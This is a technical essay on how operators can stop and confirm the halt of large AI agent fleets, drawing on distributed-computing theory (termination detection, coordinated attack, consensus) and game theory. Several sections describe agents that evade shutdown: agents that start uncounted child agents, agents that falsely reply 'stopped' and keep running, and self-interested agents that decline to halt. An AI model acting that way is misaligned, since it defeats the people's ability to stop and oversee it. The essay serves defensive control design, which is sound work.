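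A simple protocol is enough to stop every agent and confirm that all have stopped. Each agent halts when it receives the order, and the software around it then sends the controller a reply. If the example fleet's network delivers every message within 500 milliseconds, the controller will have all 1,000 replies within a second of sending the order. If the software waits for the agent's unfinished actions to end before replying, collecting the replies takes at most 61 seconds, and the controller then knows that those actions have ended too.

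The protocol works only if halted agents stay halted, because then every agent that has replied is still halted when the last reply arrives. Suppose agent 1 halts and replies at noon, but five seconds later the software that manages its machine restarts the agent, as such software often does when a program stops. When the last of the 1,000 replies arrives at ten seconds past noon, the controller has a full set, but agent 1 is running, and the whole fleet may never have been halted at once.

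### Why a message must follow every halt

Chandy and Misra prove in *How Processes Learn* (1986) that a process can learn a new fact about another only through a chain of messages from the other. The chain can be a single message or pass through other processes. This limits how far a cleverer protocol could reduce the number of replies needed to confirm the stop.

To see why, suppose agent 7 has halted but no chain of messages leads from its halt to the controller. Take the run so far, and remove the halt, everything agent 7 did afterwards, and everything at other agents that depended on these events. None of the removed events happened at the controller, because otherwise there would be a chain. The remaining events form another possible run, in which the controller has the same local history but agent 7 has not halted. So the controller does not know that agent 7 has halted.

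Confirming that 1,000 agents have halted therefore takes at least 1,000 messages, because each agent's chain starts with a message from that agent. The operator can reduce the controller's load by arranging the agents in 20 groups of 50. In each group, 49 agents reply to a leader, which sends the controller one message once it has received all their replies and has also halted. The fleet still sends 1,000 messages, but the controller receives only 20.

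The chain must also start after the halt. A reply that an agent sends before it has halted shows only that the order arrived.

Chandy and Misra also prove a result about how knowledge is lost. If the controller knows that an agent is halted, and the agent is running later, a chain of messages must have led from the controller to the agent in between. So if an agent could restart without such a chain, the controller can learn from its reply only that it halted at some time, not that it is still halted. To make replies reliable, an operator can require a release from the controller before any halted agent restarts. The agent must then ignore work that the controller sent before the stop, even if it arrives an hour late. One way to do this is to number the stop orders and have a halted agent accept only a release that carries the number of the latest stop order it has received.

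Chandy and Misra show that while a fact about one process is changing, the other processes cannot determine whether it is true. So no dashboard can show exactly which agents are running at every moment.

Their model has no clocks, and they note that most of their results do not carry over to models with time. If delays are at most 500 milliseconds, for example, the controller can wait for 520 milliseconds instead of collecting replies. But waiting is reliable only if every machine works properly. If the software on one machine hangs, a controller that only waits will wrongly count that machine's agent as halted, whereas collecting replies would show that one is missing.

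### 999 replies and one silence

Suppose the controller has replies from 999 agents and nothing from agent 613. There are several possible explanations:

- The order has not reached agent 613, which is still running.
- Agent 613 has halted, but its reply has not arrived.
- Its machine crashed before it could reply.
- It received the order and kept running.

The controller's history is the same in every case. If delays have no bound, waiting longer does not help. The controller cannot even establish that the machine has crashed, because, as Chandy and Misra prove, no process can detect another's failure without a time-out. A process sends nothing after it fails, so no message can report the failure. A time-out is reliable only if there are known limits on how long messages and processing take.

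The controller also can't safely assume that a silent agent has probably halted. If the network loses 1% of messages and the controller sends each order once, about 20 of the 1,000 agents will be silent on average. About ten of them never received the order, and the other ten halted but the network lost their replies. A silent agent is therefore about as likely to be running as halted, even if no machine has crashed and every agent obeys.

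The 999 replies are still useful because the controller knows which agents sent them. Suppose an engineer wants to restore a database from backup, and only 40 agents can write to it. If all 40 have replied, the engineer can go ahead. If agent 613, which has not replied, is one of the 40, the database can block its account and confirm the block. The engineer then knows that agent 613 cannot write to the database, even if it is still running.

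The controller should check the replies against a list of names instead of counting them. If it resends the order to slow agents, one of them may reply twice, and the count can reach 1,000 while agent 613 is still running.

Some agents may still be running after most of a group goes silent together. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 incident stopped at once on 12 July for unknown reasons, but others kept running until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

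### When agents start other agents

So far the controller has known whose replies to wait for, but it may not if agents can start other agents. Suppose agent 400 asks a cloud service to start a new agent, and halts a second later when the stop order arrives. The controller receives all 1,000 replies within a second of sending the order. The cloud service takes two minutes to prepare the machine, so a 1,001st agent starts work after all the replies have arrived.

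Each agent could list in its reply the agents it has started. The list must also include agents it has requested that are not running yet, because when all 1,000 agents have halted, the new agent exists only as a request in transit.

Computer scientists call the general problem termination detection. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) defines a computation as terminated when every process is passive and no messages are in transit. A passive process does nothing until a message wakes it. Asking each process in turn whether it is passive isn't enough. Suppose process A answers that it is passive. Process B then sends A a job, finishes its own work and answers that it is passive too. Both answers were true when given, but A is now working.

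What processes can detect about termination depends on what they know about the network beforehand. In *Termination Detection of Local Computations*, Godard, Métivier and Tel (2010) distinguish four cases and show that they form a strict hierarchy: processes detect nothing, a process detects that its own part is finished, an observer spread across the network detects the end, or the processes detect that the whole computation is finished. Their conditions include whether processes know the size of the network and whether they have distinct identities. An operator whose agents can start others without a record doesn't know the size of the fleet or the identities of some of its members.

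Safra's algorithm, which Fokkink and colleagues adapt, shows how useful a fixed list of members can be. A token travels around a ring of processes. Each process passes the token on only when it is passive, adding the number of messages it has sent minus the number it has received. If the total is zero after a full round, every message might have arrived. But a message can overtake the token, which then counts the message's arrival but not its sending. A process that may have received such a message marks the token, which forces another round.

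In the example fleet, one round takes 1,000 messages in sequence, or 20 to 500 seconds. The ring also has to include every agent from the beginning, so it does not suit a fleet that is still growing.

### Following the tree

An algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published in 1980 does not need a list in advance. It builds a tree as the work spreads, and the tree shrinks again as processes finish. Misra and Chandy, in *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes* (1982), adapt it to a different kind of network. For a fleet, the original works like this:

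1. The controller is the root of the tree.
2. An agent outside the tree joins it when it first receives work. The sender becomes its parent, and the agent does not answer yet.
3. An agent that is already in the tree answers any further work message as soon as it arrives.
4. Every agent counts the work messages it has sent that are still unanswered.
5. When an agent has halted and its count is zero, it answers its parent and leaves the tree.
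6. When the controller's count is zero, every agent has halted.

Suppose the controller has started agent P, P has started Q and R, and R has started S. Q has also sent R an extra job, which R answered at once because it was already in the tree. Now the controller sends P a stop order, and each agent forwards the order to the agents it has started. These orders are separate from the work messages, so they don't affect the counts:

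| What happens | Controller's count | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P and R halt, but cannot answer yet | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q halts and answers P | 1 | 1 | Left | 1 | 0 |
| S halts and answers R | 1 | 1 | Left | 0 | Left |
| R answers P | 1 | 0 | Left | Left | Left |
| P answers the controller | 0 | Left | Left | Left | Left |

The controller never had to know that S existed. If each message takes at most 500 milliseconds, then within 1.5 seconds of S halting, the controller learns that everything has halted.

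P and R halted early but had to wait for their children, so the software that keeps the count must continue running after the agent halts. If an operator shuts down R's whole machine as soon as R halts, S cannot send its answer to R, and the controller waits forever.

The algorithm works because every running agent is in the tree and is included in its parent's count, so the parent must wait for it. If a request to start an agent is still in transit, the sender's count includes the request, so the sender cannot leave the tree. A controller with a count of zero therefore has no agents left below it. In the earlier example, agent 400 could not have answered until the new agent had started, received the stop order and halted.

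In this example, agents received five work messages and sent back five answers. Misra and Chandy show that the number of answers never exceeds the number of work messages. Chandy and Misra prove that any method of detecting termination sometimes needs at least as many extra messages as the computation itself used, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

That could add a lot of overhead if 1,000 agents have sent each other a million jobs. But the general algorithm has to count jobs only because a job can wake a passive process. If halted agents refuse all work until the controller releases them, the algorithm needs to count only the messages that start new agents. Each agent then answers once, after it has halted and all the agents it started have answered. A fleet of 1,000 agents therefore sends 1,000 answers, the minimum for confirming a stop when there is no bound on message delay.

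### An agent outside the tree

Now suppose R also started an agent T that R's count did not include, for example by scheduling a job on a cloud account. Every row of the table stays the same. R answers P when S has halted, P answers the controller, and the controller's count falls to zero while T is still running.

T can then undo part of the stop. If halted agents still accept work, T can send a job to R after R has left the tree. By the second rule, R joins again, with T as its parent. R starts working and answers T when it finishes. This creates a new tree with T at its root, and no answer from it ever reaches the controller. If halted agents refuse work until the controller releases them, T cannot restart R, but it can still start new agents.

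For confirming a stop, an unregistered agent is therefore worse than a silent one, because it makes the controller report a complete stop that has not happened, while a silent agent only makes the controller wait, perhaps forever. If R could have started T without anyone counting it, the controller's history is the same whether or not R did. So the controller does not know that every agent has halted, even in runs where every agent has.

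The operator can close this gap by letting a single service start agents, and by giving agents no other way to obtain a machine. A confirmed stop then has four steps:

1. The controller tells the service to approve no more starts.
2. The service confirms this and sends its final list, including agents it has approved that are not running yet.
3. The controller sends a stop order to every agent on the list, and cancels the starts that are still pending.
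4. It waits for a reply from each agent, or for confirmation that the agent will never start.

The service runs on one machine, so there is a definite moment after which the list cannot grow. Khan's gate has the same advantage for actions. In an emergency, the controller should send stop orders to the agents it already knows about before doing any of this, then use the final list to find the rest.

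If the agents can rent machines from another company, the service's list is incomplete. The operator can compare that list with the cloud provider's list of running machines. This comparison would reveal T if T runs in the operator's account, but not an agent in somebody else's account or one running as an extra program on a machine the operator already knows about.

### What guidance for operators leaves out

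Standards for operators have begun to cover shutdown, but they may treat the system being shut down as a single program. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity released its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026, as PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reported. NIST, the US standards agency, has a general framework for managing AI risk, which the profile extends to AI agents.

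Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (March 2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but criticises its advice on shutdown. The profile recommends automatic shutdowns when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to keep agents from getting around either. According to the review, this advice assumes that there is one entity to terminate. An agent may already have given tasks to other agents, shared its access keys with them and started parallel work, and the review points out that shutting down the original agent does not stop the others.

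The theory supports this criticism. When a parent halts, its children's local histories stay the same until a message reaches them, so nothing prompts them to stop. If the parent had the only record of them, killing it may also destroy the information the controller needs to find them. An operator should therefore save an agent's list of children before killing the agent, or keep the list somewhere else from the start.

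The reviewer proposes controls from a separate framework of their own. They include a kill switch that saves the agent's state and keeps a permanent log, a way to isolate an agent and reverse its changes, protection for messages between agents, and limits on how often agents act and how much they spend. The limits could keep a fleet from growing quickly, and a saved state might include a list of child agents. But the reviewer does not mention a record of which agent started which, or a requirement to wait for the child agents' replies. An operator could adopt all of these controls and still report a complete stop while a child agent was running.

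## Stopping with high probability

No protocol can guarantee that either all agents stop or none do on a network that loses messages permanently, but an operator might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that only some agents stop. How hard this is to achieve depends on how the network loses messages and on whether the agents follow their instructions or work out for themselves whether halting benefits them.

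### Sending the order several times

In the example fleet, each message has an independent 1% chance of loss. If the controller sends every agent one order, the chance that all 1,000 receive it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Extra copies improve this quickly:

| Copies sent to each agent | Chance that a given agent misses them all | Chance that every agent gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.00004 |
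| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.99999 |

With n agents, k copies and a loss rate of q, the chance that some agent misses every copy is about n × q^k, as long as that number is small. At a loss rate of 1%, each extra copy divides this chance by 100, so a fleet 100 times larger needs only one more copy to be as reliable. Among the 500 pairs of payment agents, one copy leaves an average of about ten pairs with one agent halted and the other running, while three copies leave an average of 0.001.

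The controller can save messages by resending only to agents that have not replied. Three rounds then take about 1,020 orders instead of 3,000, with the same chance of reaching everyone. But the controller must wait one second for replies before each new round, so an agent that misses the first two orders may run for 2.5 seconds before the third arrives.

For two agents, no protocol does better than resending against this kind of loss. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir et al., 2026) describes a model in which processes start with a value of 0 or 1, exchange messages in rounds and must end up with the same value. If the loss rate q is at most one half, the lowest possible chance that two processes disagree after r rounds is q^r. At 1% loss, the chance of disagreement after three rounds is one in a million, the same as the chance of losing all three copies of an order.

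If the network loses more than half of its messages, a different rule makes disagreement less likely. Each of the two agents adopts the value it receives from the other, and keeps its own if it receives nothing. If 1 means "I have the order to halt" and 0 means "I do not", an agent that has the order drops it when it receives a 0. After one round, the agents are more likely to agree than if each had halted on receiving the order, but less likely to have both halted. An operator who wants the agents to stop should therefore consider how often a protocol halts both of them, as well as how rarely it leaves them in disagreement.

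For larger groups, Patt-Shamir and colleagues assume that each broadcast reaches either everyone or no one. If each broadcast is lost with probability q, their two-round method leaves n processes in disagreement with probability q^n. For 1,000 agents and 1% loss, the chance is one in 10^2000. No real network is that reliable, because a fault that affects many messages at once is far more likely than that.

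### Losses with a shared cause

A loss rate of 1% can come from very different networks. The table gives the chance that all 1,000 agents receive the order, if the controller sends all the copies close together:

| Cause of the 1% loss | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| The network loses each message independently | 0.00004 | 0.999 |
| Outages cut the controller off from the whole fleet 1% of the time | 0.99 | 0.99 |
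| The agents are at 20 sites, and separate outages cut off each site 1% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 |

When outages are shared, a single copy does much better than the calculation that assumes independence predicts, but sending more copies doesn't help, because even a hundred fail if they are all sent during the same outage.

The second and third networks also fail in different ways. When an outage cuts off the controller, no agent halts. This satisfies the all-or-none rule but is no use in an emergency. With separate sites, there is an 18% chance that at least one site is cut off, in which case the 50 agents at each cut-off site keep running while the others halt.

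An operator can look for shared causes of message loss in the fleet's logs. If losses are independent, the network should lose two successive copies sent to the same agent about once in 10,000 attempts. If this happens once in 200 attempts, calculations like those in the first table are badly wrong.

To get past an outage, the controller must keep sending until the outage ends or use another route. Suppose a second network also reaches each site 99% of the time, and its outages are unrelated to the first network's. Both networks then fail at a given site one time in 10,000, and the chance of reaching all 20 sites rises from 0.82 to 0.998. Permissions that expire unless renewed can stop agents without a message getting through, but an outage that blocks renewals can also halt agents that should have kept running.

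### Losses in the worst places

Some guarantees must hold no matter which messages are lost. Computer scientists model this with an adversary, an imagined opponent who chooses which messages the network loses. Sending three copies of the order doesn't help here, because the adversary can drop all three to one agent and deliver all the others.

Varghese and Lynch published a protocol in 1992 that limits what such an adversary can do by having the participants act partly at random. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets it out for a fixed number of rounds, R. For a fleet, it could work like this:

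1. Each participant has an input, which is 1 if it is ready for a stop and 0 if there must be no stop. The controller takes part too, and its input is 1 only if it has ordered a stop.
2. The controller draws a whole number from 1 to R at random. This is the key, and the controller includes it in its messages.
3. In every round, each participant sends all the others everything it has learned so far.
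4. Each participant keeps an information level, which starts at 0. When it has heard that all the others have reached at least level k, it moves up to level k + 1.
5. After the last round, an agent halts if it knows the key, its level is at least as high as the key, and all the inputs are 1. Otherwise it carries on.

To see how the key limits the damage, consider two participants, A and B, with ten rounds and both inputs equal to 1. A draws the key. The adversary delivers every message for the first six rounds, then drops every message from B to A from round 7 onwards. After six rounds, both participants are at level 6. In round 7, B receives a message that A has reached level 6, so B moves to level 7. A receives nothing and stays at level 6.

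| Key | A, at level 6 | B, at level 7 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Halts | Halts | 60% |
| 7 | Carries on | Halts | 10% |
| 8 to 10 | Carries on | Carries on | 30% |

The adversary can choose where the split in levels occurs, but it cannot make the final levels differ by more than one. This holds for a group of any size, because B reaches level 7 only after hearing that every other participant has reached level 6, and levels never fall. If the final levels are 6 and 7, the group disagrees only when the key is 7. The levels depend on which messages arrived and not on the key, so the chance of disagreement is 1 in R.

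The adversary must choose which messages are lost without knowing the key. If it could read the key in a message, it could make one agent stop without the other every time. For example, if the key was 7, it could start dropping B's messages in round 7.

### What a thousand rounds would cost

The fleet needs 1,000 rounds to reduce the chance of a split to one in a thousand. If rounds start at agreed clock times, each has to last 520 milliseconds, the same margin that a scheduled stop needs. The whole exchange then takes almost nine minutes and requires about a billion messages, and no agent halts until it is over. Reducing the chance of a split to one in a million would take six days.

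The protocol is also sensitive to ordinary losses, because it guarantees that the agents halt only if every message arrives. At 1% loss, each participant in the fleet misses about ten messages per round and usually learns their contents from the others one round later, so its level rises about once every two rounds. After 1,000 rounds the levels are near 500, so the key is too high about half the time and the whole fleet keeps running. If losses are independent, sending every message five times within each round would nearly remove this problem, but it would take five billion messages.

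Agents that are each doing harm on their own should therefore not use this protocol. It might suit a planned stop for a small group if a split would cause serious problems but a delay would not.

### Levels as depths of knowledge

A June 2026 paper, *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, shows that information levels measure the iterated knowledge introduced earlier. Let φ describe everyone's inputs. Participant p is at level n, for n of at least 1, exactly when

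K_p E^(n−1) φ holds and K_p E^n φ does not

At level 2, for example, p knows that everyone knows the inputs. The key is therefore the depth of knowledge an agent needs before it halts. If that depth were fixed at 7, the adversary could always leave one agent at level 7 and another at level 6. With a random key, the adversary has to guess the required depth.

The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do better. With R rounds, the chance of disagreement in the worst case is at least

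1/R

Varghese and Lynch proved an earlier lower bound of 1/(R + 1). Their protocol achieves 1/R, so the new bound is exact. The new bound assumes an adversary that fixes the inputs and message losses in advance, can drop any or all messages in any round, and cannot see the random draws. A protocol must keep everyone running if any input is 0 and halt everyone if all inputs are 1 and all messages arrive.

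In outline, this is because an agent's chance of halting can rise only slowly with its level. Let ε be the largest chance of disagreement and all inputs be 1.

1. An agent at level 0 has not learned some other participant's input. That input might be 0, so the agent must carry on. Its chance of halting is zero.
2. An agent at level j cannot rule out that another is only at level j − 1. If their chances of halting differed by more than ε, they would disagree more often than ε allows. So each level adds at most ε.
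3. If every message arrives, an agent reaches level R at most, and it must halt. So Rε is at least 1.

The older proof allowed an agent at level 0 to halt with probability up to ε. Correcting this probability to zero removes the extra 1 from R + 1.

The bound depends heavily on the adversary's ability to block every message in a round. The paper also considers a model in which at least one message gets through in every round. The lower bound in that model is only c/3^R, for some constant c, which does not rule out protocols that need far fewer rounds.

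An operator must therefore decide which message losses a guarantee has to cover. Sending three copies of an order leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a split if losses are independent. Varghese and Lynch's protocol takes 1,000 rounds to reach the same chance, but that figure holds for any losses that do not depend on the key.

### Agents that weigh their own payoffs

So far, the agents have halted whenever their rules required it. Agents that each pursue their own payoff may not, even if they would all gain from stopping together. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) analyses two players who want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which joint action would benefit them. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin 1996) applies Rubinstein's argument to the two generals, with payoffs that also fit a pair of trading agents.

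Suppose the market is faulty one day in ten, and only agent A can detect this. Each agent gets the following payoffs:

| | The other agent halts | The other agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, market faulty | 1 | −10 |
| Halt, market sound | −10 | −10 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |

When the market is faulty, A's software automatically sends B a message. B's software confirms it, A's software confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message. At 1% loss, an average of 99 messages get through. Each agent can see how many messages its own software has sent and then chooses whether to halt. The argument goes up one message at a time:

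1. If the market is sound, A carries on.
2. If B has received nothing, the market is almost certainly sound (99.9%), so B carries on.
3. Suppose A has reported a fault and received no confirmation. Either the network lost A's message, which had a 1% chance, or it delivered the message and lost B's confirmation, which had a 0.99% chance. So there is a 50.25% chance that B has received nothing and will carry on. If A halts, it can expect to lose at least 4.5, so it carries on.
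4. Suppose B has received A's message but no answer to its confirmation. By the same calculation, A is more likely than not to be in the position of step 3, where it carries on. So B carries on too.

The same reasoning applies however many messages the agents exchange, so neither ever halts. The argument holds even if faults are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* uses probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for the two cases. With those probabilities and 1% message loss, a player who hears nothing would still be 99% sure there was nothing to report.

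If the fault were common knowledge, both agents halting would be an equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by acting differently on its own. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls the change a sharp discontinuity, because the players' knowledge can reach any finite depth without making joint action an equilibrium. According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, the result also holds with more than two players and with more realistic timing of messages.

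Agents that follow fixed rules avoid all this. If A always halts when it detects a fault, and B always halts when it gets A's first message, they halt together on 99% of faulty days. A gains an average of 0.089 a day and B gains 0.099, whereas both gain nothing in Rubinstein's equilibrium. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination with high probability is relatively easy for processors that follow their instructions, and doesn't require any strong form of shared belief.

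People do not usually behave as the game predicts. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) cites several experiments in which many people chose the risky joint action after finitely many messages, and he argues that this can be rational. The prediction requires the players to be rational and to have common belief that they are. Lederman shows that it no longer follows if their belief in each other's rationality goes only to some finite depth. A general might then attack after three messages because he thinks any sensible person would. A designer cannot be sure that language-model agents would reason like either Rubinstein's players or Lederman's general, so a safe design should not depend on either kind of reasoning.

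### High shared belief instead of common knowledge

Very high shared belief can be enough for self-interested agents, although Rubinstein's result might suggest that they need common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced common p-belief, where p is a probability. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, say that φ is common p-belief if everyone believes φ with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end.

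Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent definition without the list. φ is common p-belief if there is some true statement X such that, whenever X is true, every agent gives X and φ each a probability of at least p.

In the example fleet, let X be "every agent has received the order". If the controller sends three copies and losses are independent, an agent that has the order assigns probability 0.999 to all the others having it too. So whenever X is true, X is common 0.999-belief, even though no agent has sent a confirmation. With separate outages at 20 sites, that probability is only 0.83, the chance that the other 19 sites are all connected.

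A joint action is a strict equilibrium if anyone who deviated from it alone would be worse off. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, explains that if a joint action would be a strict equilibrium under common knowledge, and the players' payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief with p close enough to 1, then there is an equilibrium in which the players almost always take that action. Morris and Shin add that common p-belief is also necessary for this kind of approximate coordination among self-interested players.

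How close to 1 the probability must be depends on the payoffs. A trading agent that knows the market is faulty gains 1 if the other halts too and loses 10 if it halts alone, so halting is worthwhile if the other halts with a probability of at least 10/11, or about 0.91. In the e-mail game, the fault is never common p-belief for any p of 0.5 or more, however many messages arrive. An agent that gets no reply to its last message thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message was lost.

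The automatic confirmations cause this problem. If B's software sends none, A learns nothing from the lack of a reply, and the probability it assigns to B having received the message stays at 0.99. If B halts whenever it gets the message, A can expect to gain 0.89 by halting. When B gets the message, it knows that A has detected a fault and will halt. There is then an equilibrium in which both agents halt on 99% of faulty days.

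If the penalty for halting alone were 1,000 instead of 10, one message would no longer be enough, because A would need a probability of about 0.999 that it would not halt alone. Three copies of the order, still without confirmations, would be enough, since they would raise that probability to 0.999999. Confirming the order can do harm with agents like these, but a controller that needs confirmations can still collect them, as long as the agents cannot see them before deciding whether to halt.

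However, the result shows only that an equilibrium with joint halting exists. If each trading agent expects the other to carry on, carrying on is also an equilibrium, even with a thousand copies of the message. Coordination is harder if agents choose from a continuous range, such as how far to cut their trading. Morris and Shin describe a game in which everyone wants to match the others, and the best common choice varies. Even if the best choice is common p-belief with p very close to 1, the players make the same choice every time in the only equilibrium, regardless of which choice is best.

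An operator can usually avoid these problems by having ordinary software halt each agent when the order arrives. The chance of success then depends on the network and the software, not on the agents' payoffs. If agents must decide for themselves, for example because they belong to different owners, their payoffs matter as much as the number of messages. It also helps to reduce the loss an agent suffers when it halts alone. In the example with confirmations, if that loss were below 0.99 instead of 10, A would do better to halt as soon as it detected a fault, provided that B halts when it gets the message.

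## When machines crash or agents disobey

Most of the guarantees so far assume that machines keep working and agents follow their instructions, so that only the network and the clocks cause trouble. But an agent that should halt can also fail in ways of its own:

- It crashes. Its machine stops working and sends nothing more, although some messages may have gone out just before.
- It omits messages. The agent follows its instructions, but a faulty connection loses some of what it sends or receives.
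- It disobeys. The agent receives the order, replies "stopped" and carries on.

A crashed agent does no further harm unless something restarts it. An agent with a bad connection stops once the order reaches it, so the controller can resend the order or try another route. Resending doesn't help with an agent that disobeys, because it already has the order. Theorists call disobedience a Byzantine failure, in which a machine may depart from its protocol in any way, including by sending false messages.

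### Why one controller needs no vote

A single controller can decide to stop the fleet without needing agreement from other machines, but it can crash while sending the order, say after reaching 400 of 1,000 agents. To deal with this, each agent's software can forward the order to all the other agents before halting its own agent. If messages between working machines always arrive, all the working machines get the order once one machine that keeps working has it. Forwarding among 1,000 agents takes up to 999,000 messages.

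If the controller crashes before it sends anything, nobody can stop the fleet. An operator may copy the controller onto several servers, say 21, but then the servers can disagree. An engineer's request to stop might reach ten of them while the other eleven keep giving the agents new work. The servers need to settle on one decision even if some of them crash, a problem computer scientists call consensus. A fleet of 1,000 agents that decide among themselves whether to stop has the same problem.

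The operator can let any one server stop the fleet without a vote, but require the servers to agree before the fleet resumes. One faulty server can then halt the whole fleet by mistake, but that risk is usually better than leaving the agents running in an emergency while the servers vote.

### One possible crash

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that servers cannot guarantee consensus if even one of them may crash and nothing limits how long messages and computations take. Suppose each server starts with a 1 if it has a request to stop and a 0 if it does not. A protocol should meet three conditions:

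- No two servers decide differently.
- Each decision is possible for some set of inputs, which excludes a protocol that always carries on.
- Some server eventually decides, as long as no more than one crashes.

The network in this proof is more reliable than the one in the two generals problem, because it delivers every message exactly once. But a message can take arbitrarily long, the servers have no synchronised clocks, and they cannot tell a crashed server from a slow one. Each server's next step depends only on its state and the message it receives, so it cannot make random choices.

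Call a state of the whole system open if both decisions could still follow from it.

1. Some starting state is open. If none were, the inputs alone would determine the decision. Change the inputs one server at a time, from a set that leads to 0 to a set that leads to 1. At some point, changing one server's input, say server 5's, changes the decision. But server 5 might crash before it sends anything. The others would then have the same histories with either input, so they would make the same decision.
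2. From an open state, the network can always deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the state open. Suppose this fails for a message m to server 5. Then there are two states, one step apart, such that delivering m in the first settles the decision as 0 and delivering it in the second settles it as 1. If the step between them happens at another server, it makes no difference whether that step or the delivery of m comes first. The same final state would then be settled as both 0 and 1. If the step happens at server 5, suppose that server falls silent. The others must decide without it, in case it has crashed. But it may only be slow, and its next steps could still settle the decision either way, which contradicts the decision the others have made.
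3. Start in an open state and repeat step 2, taking the servers in turn and delivering each one's oldest message. Every server keeps working and every message arrives, but nobody ever decides.

No server crashes in this endless run. The servers fail to decide because they have to allow for a crash.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the servers will finish, but they can still be designed never to disagree, at the risk of waiting forever. Fischer and colleagues also conclude that every protocol for committing a transaction on such a network has a period when one slow process can hold up all the others indefinitely, as the coordinator can in two-phase commit.

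They recommend more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as finishing with probability 1, rather than concluding that consensus is impossible in practice. They also give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of the servers are working at the start and none crashes later. With 21 servers, it works even if ten are dead from the beginning, and the others don't need to be told which ones. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, extended the theorem by varying the conditions on timing.

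So an operator cannot rely on a replicated controller to reach a decision by any particular time if the network has no limit on message delays. The theorem does not apply when any one server may order a stop, because that server does not have to wait for the others.

### Eleven rounds or two

Time limits make consensus possible. Suppose the 21 servers have the example fleet's clocks and its 500-millisecond limit on message delay, and at most t of them crash. In each 520-millisecond round, every server sends all the information it has to the others. A server that crashes during a round may reach only some of them.

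If all the working servers must decide in the same round, t + 1 rounds are enough. With at most t = 10 crashes, at least one of the 11 rounds has no crash. In that round all the working servers share everything they know, so from then on they have the same information about the inputs. After round 11 they all apply the same rule, such as "stop if any server had a request", without needing to know which round had no crash.

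It is less obvious why they need 11 rounds when nobody crashes. Consider three servers, A, B and C, of which at most one may crash. All three have a request to stop, and after one round each has received the other two's inputs. The table starts with this run and changes what happens to C:

| Run | C's input | C's message reaches | Server with the same history in the next run down |
|---|---|---|---|
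| 1 | Stop | A and B | A |
| 2 | Stop | A only | B |
| 3 | Stop | Nobody | A and B |
| 4 | Carry on | Nobody | B |
| 5 | Carry on | A only | A |
| 6 | Carry on | A and B | |

Anything that is common knowledge among the working servers in run 1 is also common knowledge in run 6, by the same argument that links the runs of the two generals. Repeating the steps for B and then A gives a run in which no server had a request. The servers must carry on in that run, so after one round of run 1 it cannot be common knowledge that they should stop. So they can't decide to stop together yet, even though each of them knows that all three have a request.

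The more servers may crash, the longer the doubt lasts, because one crash can hide the evidence of another. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) proves a lemma about how long it lasts when faulty servers omit messages and at most t servers can fail. Suppose two runs differ only in how one server fails after round k, and each has at most f faulty servers. Then the same facts are common knowledge in both runs for another t + 1 − f rounds. For example, a run without failures and a run where a single server is silent from the start correspond to k = 0 and f = 1. The same facts are common knowledge in both through the end of round t, so the earliest round in which the servers can decide together is t + 1.

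If the servers may decide in different rounds, two rounds are enough when no server crashes. After round 1, server A has all 21 inputs, but it should not act yet, because C may have been the only server with a request and its message may have reached only A. If A ordered a stop and then crashed, the others might never learn of the request. In round 2, each server reports which inputs it has. If A receives 20 reports that each list all 21 inputs, A knows that every server will apply the same rule to the same inputs, so it can act. A server that misses a report can wait until round 11 and will then make the same decision as A.

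| Requirement, with t = 10 and no crashes | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All servers decide in the same round | 11 | 5.72 seconds |
| All servers make the same decision | 2 | 1.04 seconds |

Deciding simultaneously therefore adds 4.68 seconds. Operators rarely need simultaneous decisions, because even if the agents have to halt at nearly the same time, the order can name a clock time for halting.

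### How early crashes shorten the wait

Oddly, the servers can decide together sooner if some of them crash early. Dwork and Moses (1986), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, show that the pattern of crashes determines exactly how many rounds simultaneous agreement takes. Let f_k be the number of crashes that the surviving servers have detected between them by the end of round k, with f_0 = 0, and let W be the largest value of f_k − k. The servers can decide together after

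t + 1 − W

rounds. Once they have detected f crashes by round k, at most t − f more can happen, so one of the next t − f + 1 rounds has no new crash. By the end of those rounds, all the survivors know about the f crashes and everything else the group knew after round k. They can all make this calculation, so these facts are then common knowledge.

With t = 10:

| Crashes detected | W | Rounds needed |
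|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 |
| One in round 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Four in round 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Four in round 3 | 1 | 10 |
| One in each of rounds 1 to 10 | 0 | 11 |
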